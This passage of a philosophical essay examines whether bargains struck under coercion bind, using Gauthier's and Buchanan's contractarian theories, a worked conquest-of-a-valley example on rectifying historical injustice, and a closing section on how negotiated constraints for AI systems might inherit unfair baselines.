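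Gauthier's theory is then no better for C than Buchanan's. A's raid leaves her with 1 unit, and she can't ask A to bargain from the 3 she grew, because only someone who wanted her cooperation would have a reason to accept that baseline.

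## Whether people would keep a bargain struck under coercion

Gauthier's case for the proviso rests on the claim that victims won't willingly keep an agreement that starts from a predator's gains. This is also his main argument against Buchanan's disarmament contract.

Gauthier illustrates the argument with a story about masters and slaves. The masters live off the slaves' work but have to spend heavily on forcing them to do it. Both groups would be better off if the slaves served willingly and the masters put away the whips, so they strike that bargain. The former slaves then see no reason to go on serving, since they agreed only because of the coercion that the bargain ended.

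Torek summarises how Gauthier applies this reasoning to Buchanan's two-person world. With the figures from the running example, the argument goes like this:

1. Predation leaves A with 10 units and B with 2. Buchanan's contract ends the predation and gives them 15 and 7.
2. If they had bargained from direct production, the same cooperation would have given them 10 and 12. B is therefore still giving up 5 units a year because of raids that have stopped.
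3. B has a reason to go on giving them up only if the raids would otherwise return.
4. A return to the natural distribution benefits nobody, since both have more under the contract. A's threat to go back is therefore unreal.
5. If B pays anyway, A collects the proceeds of predation without the effort, and other people learn that it pays to prey on someone before bargaining with him.
6. A rational B will therefore not comply willingly.
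7. A contract that people keep willingly has to start from a position free of coercion.

The incentive to prey on others before bargaining can be strong. In this example, raiding increases A's holdings by only 2 units, from 8 to 10, but it increases his settlement by 5, from 10 to 15, because it also reduces B's holdings by 8. Even someone who barely broke even on his raids would have a reason to carry them out before the talks.

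### Narrow and broad compliance

Gauthier cares about willing compliance because he wants agreements to hold without a Hobbesian sovereign to enforce them. Hobbes imagined a "Fool" who asks why he should keep a covenant when breaking it would pay. Uzan-Milofsky (2006) says in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* that Hobbes gave the Fool a political answer, a ruler who punishes him, while Gauthier looks for a moral answer.

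Gauthier's answer is constrained maximization, the disposition to keep agreements with others who are disposed to keep them, even when cheating would pay. MacIntosh's summary in *Two Gauthiers?* is that this disposition is rational because it brings a person the highest utility he can practically get in dealings with such people, who would refuse to deal with a known cheat. The argument requires people to be "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions fairly accurately, though not with certainty.

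A constrained maximizer still has to decide which agreements to enter and keep. A broadly compliant person cooperates whenever this leaves him better off than no cooperation. A narrowly compliant person cooperates only on terms that are close to fair and efficient. If B is broadly compliant, he will accept 3 of the 22 units, because predation would leave him with 2. If A knows this, he can offer B 3 and keep 19. If B is narrowly compliant, he will hold out for close to 12.

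Koons (1994) reconstructs Gauthier's case for narrow compliance in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*. If broad compliance were rational, it would also be rational for others to insist on the largest share. In a society of narrow compliers, nobody gains by demanding more than a fair share, because nobody will agree to it.

Gauthier then qualifies this in a passage that Uzan-Milofsky quotes, where he keeps narrow compliance but subordinates it to "the requirement of mutual benefit". The terms need only be as fair as they can be while leaving everyone better off than they would be without cooperation. In the running example, fair terms would give A only the 10 units he already gets from raiding, so B has to offer him slightly more.

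A's ability to prey on B therefore still affects the outcome. If predation gave A 13 units and B 1, Gauthier's rule would require a settlement that gave A slightly more than 13, which is less than the 17 he would get from an equal split over the natural distribution but more than the 10 he would get on fair terms. Gauthier calls B's acceptance of such a settlement "acquiescence" rather than compliance. So he already accepts that agreeing to coercive terms can be rational, although he doesn't think the victim acquires any disposition to keep them.

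### When refusal pays

The argument is weakest in claiming that a return to predation benefits nobody. A has 15 units under the contract and only 10 if he raids, but once B has refused to pay, A can no longer get 15 just by keeping the peace. He has to compare raiding with whatever B still offers him.

| Natural distribution | A's holdings if he raids | A's holdings under peace without trade | A's holdings under fair cooperation |
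|---|---|---|---|
| 6 for A and 4 for B | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 10 for A and 2 for B | 10 | 8 | 10 |

If the natural distribution is 6 and 4, Gauthier is right. An equal split from there would give A 12 and B 10, but B can safely refuse to give A more than 10, because A would lose by going back to raiding even if B offered him nothing but peace.

If the natural distribution is 10 and 2, peace alone won't satisfy A. In any single year, a small payment on top of fair terms would stop him from raiding, but over several years he has a reason to hold out for more. A year of fighting leaves A no worse off than fair terms would, while B loses 10 units. Even if A lost one extra unit a year by raiding again, he would make up a year's loss within a few months of B's return to the old contract.

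B doesn't know for certain what A will do. Let *q* be the chance that A responds to a refusal by raiding, and suppose that otherwise he accepts fair terms. On average, B then gets:

12(1 − *q*) + 2*q* = 12 − 10*q*

This is more than 7 if *q* is less than one half, so B should refuse if he thinks A is more likely to give way than to fight, provided he can survive a bad year. If 2 units would barely feed his family, he would want much better odds.

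### If A keeps his weapons or controls the state

In Gauthier's story, the masters dismantle their means of coercion before finding out whether the slaves will keep their side of the bargain. A prudent master would expect trouble and keep some means of coercion. Under the earlier slave contract, the strong person receives 6 units, compared with a net 3 from raiding. If he spends one unit a year on a guard force that rarely has to act, he still has 5. The weak person goes on working, because the contract leaves 2 units and a raid would leave 1. The strong person gains as long as he spends less than 3 units a year on guards.

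Buchanan's contract also provides for an outside enforcer from the beginning. Whether B complies then depends on whether he expects a court to seize his goods if he doesn't, rather than on whether A would find it worthwhile to raid him. If the court is reliable, B hands over what he owes even if he is unwilling, and the contract survives.

Even if A controls the state, he needs the willing compliance of the people who carry guns for him. Koons describes how an autocrat might secure this through a series of coalitions. The autocrat first makes an agreement with a small group of close supporters. Together they offer good terms to the army and officials, and this larger coalition can then impose poor terms on everyone else. Similarly, a slaveowner can pay his overseers well and rely on them to control the slaves.

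Such coalitions can be unstable. Outsiders may offer the soldiers a better position in a new coalition, so the ruler has to restrict speech and association to prevent this. Koons thinks it conceivable that this repression is so burdensome that even the ruler would be better off under a general ban on such coalitions. But a ruler whose supporters have no better option may face little risk of losing them.

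Refusal is also harder if A receives his share through the state. Uzan-Milofsky makes a similar point with athletes who have agreed not to take steroids. A runner who suspects one rival of cheating can't take steroids against that rival alone, because he would also be cheating everyone else in the race. If B's taxes pay for a road as well as for A's privileges, B can't withhold A's part without also letting down the neighbours who use the road.

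### Whether one person's refusal is worth the cost

When B refuses unfair terms, he helps to discourage predation against everyone, but he bears the cost alone. Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman built an objection to narrow compliance on this problem in 1987. Koons expresses it as a prisoner's dilemma between two people who might each meet someone demanding unfair terms:

| | The other is narrowly compliant | The other is broadly compliant |
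|---|---|---|
| You are narrowly compliant | 2 and 2 | 0 and 3 |
| You are broadly compliant | 3 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

If both people are narrowly compliant, exploitation isn't worthwhile and each gets 2. But each can get one unit more by being broadly compliant, whatever the other does, because he can then trade with exploiters as well as with fair-minded people. His own choice has almost no effect on how many exploiters there are, so he free rides on other people's refusals to trade with them. Universal narrow compliance could therefore break down as people switch one by one.

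Koons proposes a stricter disposition, which he calls recursively narrow compliance. Someone with this disposition cooperates only if his own share is fair and everyone else in the arrangement has the same disposition. He refuses to deal with exploiters or with anyone who deals with them, much as a trade union might boycott a firm that supplies an employer in a dispute. Peter Danielson had suggested a similar idea.

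Koons tests the change in a three-player game. Under Gauthier's definition, each player gets 5 if all three are narrowly compliant. A player who becomes broadly compliant still gets 5, and does better than before if one of the others turns to exploitation. Under the stricter definition, his former partners exclude him and he gets 0, so he has good reason not to switch.

But exploitation can be stable too. If two players are exploiters and the third is broadly compliant, the exploiters get 4 each and the third gets 1. He would get 0 if he alone became narrowly compliant, so he goes on accepting unfair terms. Recursively narrow compliance helps people who already live among others who share it, but a single slave who adopted it in the masters' society would only lose the little he had.

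It also demands more knowledge than Gauthier's version. B would have to judge whether C is honest, whether C would accept terms from an exploiter, and whether C's partners would. People who are only translucent may find it hard to judge all this about a stranger.

### Which terms people would regard as fair

Even if people refuse unfair terms, they need to agree on which terms are unfair. Gauthier can't settle this by defining a fair agreement as one that starts from a non-coercive baseline, because the compliance argument is supposed to show why rational people would choose that baseline.

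Koons treats the choice of a standard as a coordination problem. Suppose one standard gives two people 3 and 2 units, and another gives them 2 and 3. If each insists on a different standard, they can't cooperate and both get nothing. So each would rather accept the standard less favourable to him than have no agreement.

Like Buchanan, Koons draws on Schelling's idea of a conspicuous solution. He thinks an established practice is especially conspicuous, and borrows David Hume's example of rowers who keep to the rhythm they have already found. A society will therefore tend to keep its established idea of fairness, however arbitrary it may seem to an outsider. If everyone around A and B regards 15 and 7 as the normal division, B may find nobody to support his refusal, even if that standard came from conquest.

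Gauthier can reply that some standards encourage waste. Koons presents this reply as a choice between two baselines. If people measure gains from a non-coercive baseline, predation doesn't improve anyone's settlement, so nobody preys and each gets 3 units. If they measure from the natural distribution, someone who preys alone gets 4 and the other gets 1, so both prey and each gets 2. Since 3 is better than 2, both should choose the non-coercive baseline.

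Koons rejects this reply because people can use the natural distribution as a baseline without fighting. They could estimate what each would get in a struggle based on his natural strength and abilities, ignoring any investment in weapons or defences. A would then get credit for his ability to prey on others, but he couldn't improve his terms by raiding B or buying a sword. So the danger of inviting predation doesn't rule out a baseline that rewards only the ability to prey.

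Such a hypothetical baseline would be hard to keep free of waste. Nobody can observe A's natural strength separately from the results of his training, so he has an incentive to train and to look dangerous. B, after years of farming, may look weaker than he would be in a real struggle. A standard that ignores fighting ability would avoid these disputes, and Koons himself says that a workable standard has to be simple and easy to apply. This favours Gauthier's baseline, although people may find it hard to calculate too, as the objections to the proviso showed.

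Victims may also be able to form a coalition. In another of Koons's examples, one strong but unproductive person faces two weak but productive people. Non-coercive terms would give the strong person 2 and the producers 3 each, while terms based on the struggle would give the strong person 3 and the producers 1 each. The producers can get 2 each by cooperating with each other and confining the strong person, who would then get nothing. They can therefore insist on the non-coercive terms.

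Koons takes this as a reason to limit what anyone may claim rather than to change the baseline. He reports that Gauthier adopted such a limit in two 1988 replies to critics, one of which appeared in Social Philosophy & Policy. Under this limit, nobody may claim so much that the others would be better off cooperating without him. If A, B and C can produce 36 units together, and B and C can produce 26 without A, then A may claim at most 10.

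The limit on A's claim depends on how easily B and C can exclude him. If they had to use 4 of their 26 units to keep him out, they would have 22 left, and A could claim up to 14. Keeping out a better raider would take more units, so he could claim still more. Gauthier's reply protects victims who can organise easily, but not those whom a predator can keep divided.

Koons argues that the choice of baseline matters less in a large society, because one more member adds little to what the others can produce, and each member can claim only about what he adds. This may not hold when people form organised groups. In one example, three people who bargain separately would get 2 each. If two of them first commit to bargaining as a bloc, they get 3 each under the same rule and the third person gets 1.5. The third person would get nothing alone, so he has a reason to keep the bargain even though it treats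 him worse. Koons thinks that people who fear ending up in the minority might agree to ban such blocs. A dominant ethnic or religious group with little fear of losing its position has much less reason to agree.

### Whether victims can make their refusal credible

In *Social Contract II* (1988), Binmore takes as his motto Machiavelli's advice to study power as it is. He models bargaining as a game in which each player does what is best for himself at every stage, so a threat works only if the person making it would still want to carry it out after talks failed. This supports Gauthier when the natural distribution is 6 and 4, because A would lose by carrying out his threat to raid.

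The same principle counts against B. Binmore says that a rational player must accept a take-it-or-leave-it demand that leaves her with more than she has in the status quo. If B really faces a choice between 7 units and 2, his announcement that he will refuse 7 is no more believable than an empty threat from A.

Gauthier answers that B can become the kind of person who refuses unfair terms, and that others can see this. A would then know that offering such terms was pointless. But if people can change their dispositions in this way, A can become the kind of person who always raids a neighbour who refuses to pay, and can let B see this too. Gauthier has to explain why a victim's commitment should succeed when a predator's fails.

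He could say that everyone could share the victim's disposition without harm, since a society in which all refuse unfair terms has no wasteful fighting, whereas two people disposed to prey on each other would both suffer. This would persuade someone who didn't know whether he would be strong or weak. But in Gauthier's theory the parties know who they are. A knows that his neighbour is a poor fighter, so he has little reason to fear a world where everyone is disposed to prey on others.

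In *The Gauthier Enterprise*, from the same 1988 journal issue, Buchanan agrees with much of Gauthier's vision of a liberal society. He thinks the project largely succeeds as an argument that people *should* adopt Gauthier's moral outlook, but fails to ground such a society in rational choice. A's case supports this verdict, because A can have a self-interested reason to impose coercive terms, and B to accept them, even if everyone admires a society in which nobody accepts such terms.

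Gauthier's later work relies less on bargaining between self-interested people. Uzan-Milofsky writes that Gauthier had abandoned several key points of *Morals by Agreement* by 1993. He came to see cooperation as an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, each person prefers to cooperate if he can trust the others to do the same. Gauthier also replaced bargainers who maximise utility with people who deliberate about the terms of their society. In 2013, he asked what terms people would accept if, impossibly, they could choose them together.

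A coerced bargain could fail this later test even if the victim kept it for life, because he would never have chosen its terms. This is a clearer reason to object to slavery than a prediction that slaves will stop working. But it gives A no reason to change his conduct unless he already cares about living with others on terms they would choose.

### What coercion adds to the cost of a contract

Even if a rational victim sometimes keeps a coerced bargain, he usually needs closer supervision. Under Buchanan's contract, B keeps 7 units and hands over 5 that he would keep on fair terms. Suppose he can hide those 5, but the enforcer takes everything he has if it catches him. If *p* is the chance of being caught, B gets an average of 12(1 − *p*) by hiding them and 7 by paying, so the enforcer has to catch him more than five times in twelve to make paying the better choice. A fair contract also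 needs protection against theft, but it doesn't need inspectors to collect this payment.

Fair contracts can be hard to enforce too. Uzan-Milofsky points out that Gauthier's theory requires people to exclude cheats from the benefits of cooperation, and that it would be difficult to keep them off a road or stop them from using a lighthouse. Only the extra difficulty of enforcing the coerced bargain counts in favour of fair terms.

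Let *e* be this extra cost each year. If A and B bear it equally, A gets 15 − *e*/2 under the coerced contract, compared with 10 on fair terms. He prefers the coerced contract unless *e* is at least 10, which would use up the whole surplus over the natural distribution. If the natural distribution were 6 and 4, he would get 12 − *e*/2 and prefer fair terms once *e* exceeded 4. A weak predator can therefore have reason to bargain fairly when enforcement costs are high, but a strong one may not.

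They may still persuade a strong predator to offer better terms. In his foreword to Buchanan's essay collection *Moral Science and Moral Order* (2001), Hartmut Kliemt explains that Buchanan saw a similar reason for people to accept Rawls's difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. People who can't bind themselves to keep an agreement may choose more equal terms so that everyone will want to keep it.

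Suppose B would willingly keep a division of 13 and 9, making the extra enforcement unnecessary. A would prefer this to the enforced division of 15 and 7 if *e* was more than 4. The settlement would then need less enforcement and be fairer to B, but he would still get 3 units less than he would from a non-coercive baseline. Gauthier's argument therefore supports the claim that coercive bargains tend to need more enforcement, but not the stronger claim that rational people would always reject them.

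## Which imagined world counts as free of coercion, and what it says about old injustices

A and B can estimate their direct-production position fairly easily, because each knows what his own fields yield. But much property in the real world goes back to a conquest that nobody alive remembers. To find a non-coercive baseline for such property, we have to imagine a history without the conquest, and we can do this in more than one way.

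Suppose that five generations ago, settlers crossed the sea to a fertile valley and drove its inhabitants into the hills. The settlers' descendants now earn a total of 80 units a year in the valley. The hill people, who descend from the original inhabitants, earn a total of 20. The two groups are equal in size, and they are discussing an irrigation scheme that would raise their combined income from 100 units to 120.

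### Four comparisons for one valley

The table gives invented figures for what each group would have today in four situations. The last column divides the 120 units using the equal-split formula.

| Situation | Settlers | Hill people | Division of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other group never existed | 85 | 45 | None gives both their baseline |
| The groups never met | 40 | 45 | 57.5 and 62.5 |
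| They met, but nobody used force | 60 | 50 | 65 and 55 |
| They make no agreement now | 80 | 20 | 90 and 30 |

If the hill people had never existed, the settlers' ancestors would have found an empty valley and farmed it without fighting for it. If the settlers had never existed, the hill people would still have the valley as well as the hills. Both figures include the valley, so they add up to 130, more than the two groups can produce together.

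Surprisingly, Gauthier's absence test allows the seizure of the land. The conquest left the hill people worse off than they would be without the settlers, but the settlers, who needed only the land, are no better off than they would be without the hill people. The test would have forbidden the settlers to enslave the hill people, because they could not have had slaves in an empty valley. Torek used the same feature of the test to argue that a neighbour may take part of a grower's crop.

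The result changes if the inhabitants had cleared the fields and dug ditches. Suppose the settlers would have only 70 units today if the valley had been wild when they landed. Then 10 of their 80 units come from the work of the people they drove out, and the proviso forbids this gain. So the absence test makes the wrongness of a conquest depend on how much the victims had improved the land.

Europeans used a similar idea to justify taking land in North America. *The Agricultural Argument and Original Appropriation* (Flanagan, 1989) examines it in the writings of John Winthrop, Locke and the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel. According to this argument, the Indians neither needed the land nor really owned it, because they had not permanently enclosed and farmed it. Settlers could therefore appropriate it as if nobody owned it. The American Conservative's *Misreading Locke* notes that Locke seems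 to have been wrong about how at least some tribes farmed, and that those tribes may have met his own criteria for ownership.

Gauthier wants to rule out all taking of advantage, so he would hardly welcome a test that permits settlers to seize an unfarmed valley. He can avoid this by holding the settlers to the same condition as Eve, that others must be no worse off than under common use. The settlers fail that condition. But the condition protects the inhabitants because they were already entitled to use the valley, and the absence test alone does not establish that entitlement.

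"Never existed" and "never met" are very different baselines for people who want the same land, though they are equivalent for two Crusoes on separate islands. If the groups had never met, the settlers' ancestors would have stayed at home, where their descendants would have 40 units. The "never met" baseline therefore removes everything the settlers gained by coming to the valley, including what they could have gained by honest trade.

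In the world without force, the settlers arrive with new crops and rent part of the valley, and both groups do better than if they had never met. This comes closest to what most people would mean by a history free of coercion, but it requires the most guesswork, because the inhabitants might have refused to rent out any land, or they might have sold the whole valley cheaply.

To use a baseline free of coercion, we also have to decide which acts were coercive. Moore (2016) surveys philosophical work on colonialism and finds wide disagreement about this. Some philosophers trace its injustice to a single foundational wrong, others count two or three, and another view is that colonialism was only contingently unjust. Someone who thinks the settlers' only wrong was to take the land might imagine them paying rent for it but still governing the inhabitants without their consent. Someone who also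 counts that rule as a wrong has to imagine it away too, and may reach different figures.

### No meeting or no agreement

In *Getting the Baseline Right*, Viminitz (2016) agrees with his fellow contractarians that it is irrational to comply with a division of the gains from cooperation that worsens one's condition. He argues that "worse" should mean worse than what would happen if the parties failed to agree. He says that Gauthier and others instead use a world in which the parties never met, and that the distinction is often "a matter of life and death".

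The valley example shows why. Suppose the settlers' ancestors had offered the inhabitants a reserve in the hills worth 20 units, and would have killed them if they refused. The treaty leaves the inhabitants 25 units worse off than if the two groups had never met, which seems to make signing irrational. But without an agreement they would have been killed, so it would be strange to tell them that they were rationally required to refuse.

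Viminitz is therefore right about the decision to sign. But his comparison is a poor guide to what the settlers' descendants may keep, because a more violent threat makes a bad treaty look more generous. Gauthier can also allow the inhabitants to sign, but as acquiescence, which gives them no reason to comply with the treaty once the threat has gone.

The result of a failure to agree also depends on when it happens. On the day of the landing, it meant war. Today nobody would go to war over an irrigation scheme, so the settlers would keep their 80 units and the hill people their 20. Viminitz's comparison, applied today, therefore gives the status quo.

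Gauthier imposes the proviso on people before they bargain, while Narveson treats it as the basic constraint they would agree to. In *Social Contract*, Narveson (2016) defends Gauthier's remark that the social contract is "the only game in town" for anyone who wants a rational morality. He understands morality as a set of rules for everyone everywhere, and looks for principles that all would accept given their social and environmental circumstances.

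This avoids the charge that Gauthier brings in a moral rule before there is any agreement to support it. But people who agree not to worsen each other's situation still need to know which situation to measure from. If the two groups adopt the rule today and measure from what they now have, it forbids the hill people to retake the valley. The settlers would welcome this. The hill people might accept it for security, but they would have good reason to ask for some land first.

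Narveson could reply that the settlers' ancestors broke the rule, since it applies to everyone everywhere and so applied to them too. Then the hill people have a claim based on the past, and Narveson needs an account of how to correct old violations. The agreement to stop worsening each other's situation does not provide one.

### What Gauthier says about conquest and unequal societies

Gauthier discussed a real case, aboriginal rights in Canada, in a 1979 book review, seven years before *Morals by Agreement*. Griffin (1981), a hostile critic of the review, says in *Aboriginal Rights* that Gauthier expected recognizing these rights to cost the European community something, but far less than the compensation indigenous peoples were claiming. On Griffin's reading, Gauthier's principle ensures only that people who lose their land are materially no worse off. Griffin objects that the arguments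 work only if different moral principles apply to different peoples, and that the principles applied to Europeans protect them better.

How much this principle requires depends on when we measure. Suppose the valley's inhabitants had 15 units before the conquest. Their descendants now have 20, so the settlers could say they owe nothing. But if the settlers had never come, the hill people would have 45 today, 25 more than they have. If we fix the baseline at the old standard of living, we credit the settlers with five generations of progress that the hill people might have made themselves.

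Gauthier could not settle the matter by appealing to treaties. Griffin points out that at the time the land-cession treaties covered only about a third of Canada, and that Parliament could arguably set them aside without the other side's consent. Material compensation also does not account for the inhabitants' right to refuse. In *Delgamuukw v. British Columbia* (1997), the Supreme Court of Canada later held that compensation is ordinarily relevant to whether the Crown can justify infringing Aboriginal title. The title therefore has legal weight but does not give its holders an absolute veto.

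In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier ranks societies by their progress towards "higher stages of human development". In *Gauthier, Property Rights, and Future Generations*, Sauvé (1995) lists Gauthier's four criteria as material well-being, breadth of opportunity, average lifespan and population density. Sauvé objects that the list leaves out whether a society can sustain its standard of living. The criteria would also be a bad way to judge old conquests, because a society can become richer and more populous by taking its neighbours' land.

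Inequality raises a further problem, because Gauthier describes morals, in a phrase Lehning quotes, as "the rational agreement of equals". If the settlers landed with guns and the inhabitants had only bows, the proviso may not have bound the settlers. Suppose the hill people later gain the vote, good lawyers and enough economic importance for the settlers to want their cooperation. The proviso now applies between the two groups, but it is unclear whether it applies retroactively to the conquest. If it does not, the settlers' holdings involve no past violation. If it does, the settlers' ancestors violated it, even though they had no reason, on Gauthier's theory, to comply.

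Gauthier's argument about compliance suggests that the baseline should exclude past coercion too. The hill people have little reason to accept terms that reflect a conquest the settlers could no longer repeat. But this argument depends on the hill people's present power to refuse, so it doesn't help a group that is still weak, even if its ancestors suffered the same wrong.

### How time weakens or changes a claim

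Nozick addresses old wrongs most directly. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, a holding is just if its owner acquired it justly from nature or received it justly from someone entitled to it. A third principle, rectification, covers holdings that fail these conditions. Nozick would use historical information to estimate what would have happened without the injustice, and then require holdings to match one of the possible results. When several results are possible, he suggests weighting them by probability and using the expected value.

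Suppose historians think it equally likely that the hill people would have had 35, 50 or 65 units a year without the conquest. The expected value is 50, so they are owed 30 units a year. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron doubts that such figures have the right kind of authority, as Føllesdal reports in *Indigenous Minorities and the Shadow of Injustice Past*. To know what the inhabitants would have done with their land, we have to predict how they would have used their freedom. Even a good prediction lacks the authority of an actual choice, so I am not entitled to move into your house now just because I can predict that you will sell it to me next year.

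Waldron accepts, as a broad limit, that if every transaction had been voluntary, the original owners should have come out at least as well off as they began. Føllesdal also cites the philosopher George Sher, who thinks we can assess some claims without guessing at later choices. If people would have kept an entitlement, their original acquisition explains why they would have it today. This reasoning fits a people's homeland better than a stock of trade goods, which they would have sold long ago.

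A man who recklessly but voluntarily gambles away his farm has to accept the loss. Waldron also asks whether it is fair, then, for rectification to protect a dispossessed people from the bad luck or bad judgement that could have cost them the land anyway. Presumably the difference is that the gambler lost his farm through his own mistake, while the settlers took away the hill people's chance to make one. But this justifies compensation for a lost opportunity, which may be worth less than the valley.

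**Descendants.** Without the conquest, different people would have had children together, and at different times, so almost none of today's hill people or settlers would have been born. A hill person who would not exist without the conquest cannot say that she would have been better off if it had never happened. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). All the historical baselines in the table have this problem if we read them as claims about individuals.

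Sher later proposed a way around this problem. The settlers owed compensation to the people they drove out, but did not pay it. Those people's children were alive for part of the time the settlers withheld it, and were poorer as a result. The children therefore had a claim of their own, which the settlers also ignored, and the same happened in each later generation. On this account, each person complains about a debt that went unpaid during her own lifetime.

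Another reply is that the claim belongs to the hill people as a continuing group. Føllesdal works within a liberal tradition that resists this, because it counts only the interests of individuals. He allows that the dead had some interest in how their projects turned out, but thinks it weighs little against living people's basic needs and their control over their own lives. Gauthier gives the dead even less weight. As Sauvé notes, he holds that justice requires mutual interaction, and the people who lost the valley can no longer bargain with anyone.

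A young couple who bought a valley farm last year took nothing by force. If the hill people get the farm back without payment to the couple, the couple lose what they paid and the family who sold it to them keep the money. Waldron gives weight to expectations that later holders formed without knowing of the wrong. He argues that land matters to people partly because they build their lives around it, and that after several generations this also supports the current occupants' claim, so the original owners' property rights can fade.

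If a claim fades while the occupants refuse to honour it, they gain by refusing for longer, which is an uncomfortable consequence of the argument. The argument is also weaker when the dispossessed have protested in every generation, both because buyers then know that others dispute the title and because the hill people have built their own plans around returning. An innocent buyer's interest in staying on the farm doesn't show that the hill people should go without compensation, since a government could pay them and leave the couple where they are.

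**Improvements.** Suppose that land accounts for 25 of the settlers' 80 units, and the rest comes from their work and buildings. If the settlers handed over everything, the hill people would have 100 units, twice what they would have had in the world without force. If the settlers paid rent for the land instead, the hill people would have 45. Gauthier's distinction between labour and natural resources supports something like the rent, though the hill people could add that they lost the chance to make their own improvements.

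Unpaid rent is harder to calculate because the total depends on the interest rate, and we can't determine from historical records which rate is fair. If the settlers failed to pay one unit of rent 150 years ago, they owe about 4.5 units today at 1 per cent compound interest, and about 84 at 3 per cent.

Waldron argues that a just claim to land depends partly on how it affects others, so a title that was sound in an empty country may no longer be sound after a large rise in population. The philosopher David Lyons similarly holds that property rights cannot stay fixed through every social change. Even if the settlers had come peacefully, the inhabitants might eventually have had to share the valley. This weakens the case for returning all of it, but the need to share does not justify one group having four times the income of the other.

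### Whether ignorance favours the status quo

Buchanan avoids all these calculations because he starts from the way things are now, whatever their history. He would still start from 80 and 20 even if a complete record of the conquest turned up. His position therefore does not depend on the claim that nobody can reconstruct five generations of lost history, though one might defend it that way.

Not knowing how much the settlers owe is a weak argument for those figures anyway. The historians' estimates of 35, 50 and 65 are far apart, but all exceed 20, so we can still know that the settlers owe something. Leaving holdings alone amounts to using an estimate of 20, which the evidence makes the least plausible of the four.

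The case is different if we do not know who wronged whom. Suppose two neighbouring peoples have fought for centuries, and we have no evidence of which took more from the other. Then any transfer between them is as likely to add to an injustice as to correct one. This removes the historical reason for changing either side's holdings, though it doesn't make those holdings legitimate.

The American Conservative invokes Hume's view that if we trace the ownership of land or houses back far enough, we will find fraud and injustice. The hill people's ancestors may themselves have taken the valley from someone else. That would weaken their claim to have been its first rightful owners, but it would not give the settlers a better one. English law has long taken a similar view of smaller possessions. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose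 apprentice removed the stones. The boy won his case because a finder has a better claim than anyone except the true owner.

Uncertainty therefore affects the choice of remedy more than whether there should be one. It is a strong reason against returning particular farms to particular families, since the evidence may be too poor to match them, but a weaker reason against a payment to the whole group. Nozick suggests a rough rule for cases where the history is unclear. If victims of injustice generally end up worse off, and the poorest people are the most likely to be victims or their descendants, then society might be organised to make its worst-off group as well off as possible. Although he defended the minimal state, he thought that great past injustices could justify a more extensive one for a time.

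### Cut-off dates, partial correction and a guaranteed minimum

Someone who finds full rectification impractical can still correct part of the result. The effects in the next table are measured against the world without force, in which the settlers would have 60 units and the hill people 50. The conquest has therefore given the settlers 20 more units and left the hill people with 30 fewer. The other 10 units are the extra output the two groups would have produced in peace.

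| Proposal | Yearly transfer to hill people | Settlers and hill people before irrigation | After sharing its gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off date of today | 0 | 80 and 20 | 90 and 30 |
| Guaranteed minimum of 30 | 10 | 70 and 30 | 80 and 40 |
| Half the hill people's loss | 15 | 65 and 35 | 75 and 45 |
| The settlers' whole gain | 20 | 60 and 40 | 70 and 50 |
| The hill people's whole loss | 30 | 50 and 50 | 60 and 60 |

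No transfer restores both groups to where they would have been. If the settlers give up only their gain, the hill people remain 10 units short. If the hill people recover their whole loss, the settlers fall 10 units below what they would have had, although no living settler took part in the conquest.

The irrigation scheme is worth 10 units to each group, so the settlers will agree to any transfer of less than 10 as part of the deal. Buchanan's rule permits such a transfer. Every larger transfer in the table leaves them with less than their present 80, so someone would have to impose it.

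A cut-off date treats all holdings on that day as legitimate and forbids coercion afterwards. It requires no history from before the date and gives everyone a clear rule for the future. If the date is today, the settlers keep everything they gained by force. People who expect another amnesty may still have a reason to seize land now.

Governments can choose an earlier date. New Zealand set up the Waitangi Tribunal in 1975 to hear Māori claims that the Crown had broken the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi. At first the tribunal could examine only what the Crown had done since 1975, which left out the great land losses of the nineteenth century. In 1985 Parliament moved the date back to 1840. South Africa's Restitution of Land Rights Act of 1994 covers people who lost land after 19 June 1913, when the Natives Land Act restricted where black South Africans could own it. The 1994 act does not cover land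 that colonists took before then, which was much of the country.

Partial correction moves holdings some of the way towards the non-coercive baseline. It can allow for doubtful evidence, innocent buyers and the settlers' own work, but the proviso doesn't determine how far to go. If the settlers compensate the hill people for half their loss, they keep 5 of the 20 units they gained by force, plus whatever they saved from five generations of higher income. The method of payment also affects who bears the cost. In 1993 New Zealand's Parliament barred the tribunal from recommending the return of most privately owned land. This protects later buyers and moves the cost to taxpayers, some of whom are Māori.

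A guaranteed minimum can be applied without knowing how people acquired their holdings. If each group is to have at least 30 units, the settlers transfer 10 and keep the other 10 that they gained by force. Føllesdal gives this approach some support by ranking basic survival needs above people's interest in stable expectations. A minimum helps victims whose records have vanished. It would also protect people like C, who have nothing to offer in a bargain, though Gauthier's theory gives the others no reason to provide it.

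A guaranteed minimum is an imprecise remedy for conquest. If the hill people had worked their way up to 35 units, they would receive nothing, even though the settlers still held their land. A poor group that nobody had ever robbed would qualify for the full amount. A guarantee to a group may also never reach its poorest members, because some families in each group are richer than others.

The political theorist Robert Goodin would reopen such settlements regularly. Føllesdal reports that Goodin asks whether everyone would have agreed to a treaty had they known how it would turn out, and concludes that each generation should be able to renegotiate. The hill people would not be stuck with a treaty their ancestors signed under threat. But the new negotiators also need a baseline. If they start from present holdings, the settlers enter every negotiation with what they gained by conquest.

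## Which starting point an AI built on negotiated constraints would take over

Some researchers want to derive the limits on an AI system's conduct from an agreement among the people it affects. The agreement may be real, as when a citizens' assembly debates a rule, or the system may simulate it by working out what people would agree to if they could talk. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, favour this approach partly because it stops any one party from imposing its values on the rest. But if A and B reach an agreement from holdings of 15 and 7, it can carry A's old advantage into the system's rules, even if nobody intends this.

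### Where the baseline enters

Suppose A and B ask an AI system to settle the terms of their irrigation channel, which would raise their total from 22 units to 26. Someone first has to decide who counts as a party. If A drove another family off the upper field ten years ago and they now live in the next valley, a list of the channel's future users leaves them out. The designer may also leave out C, who has nothing to offer, by including only people whose cooperation the others need. Levine and colleagues tell their models to list everyone "involved in the situation", which might or might not include the family in the next valley.

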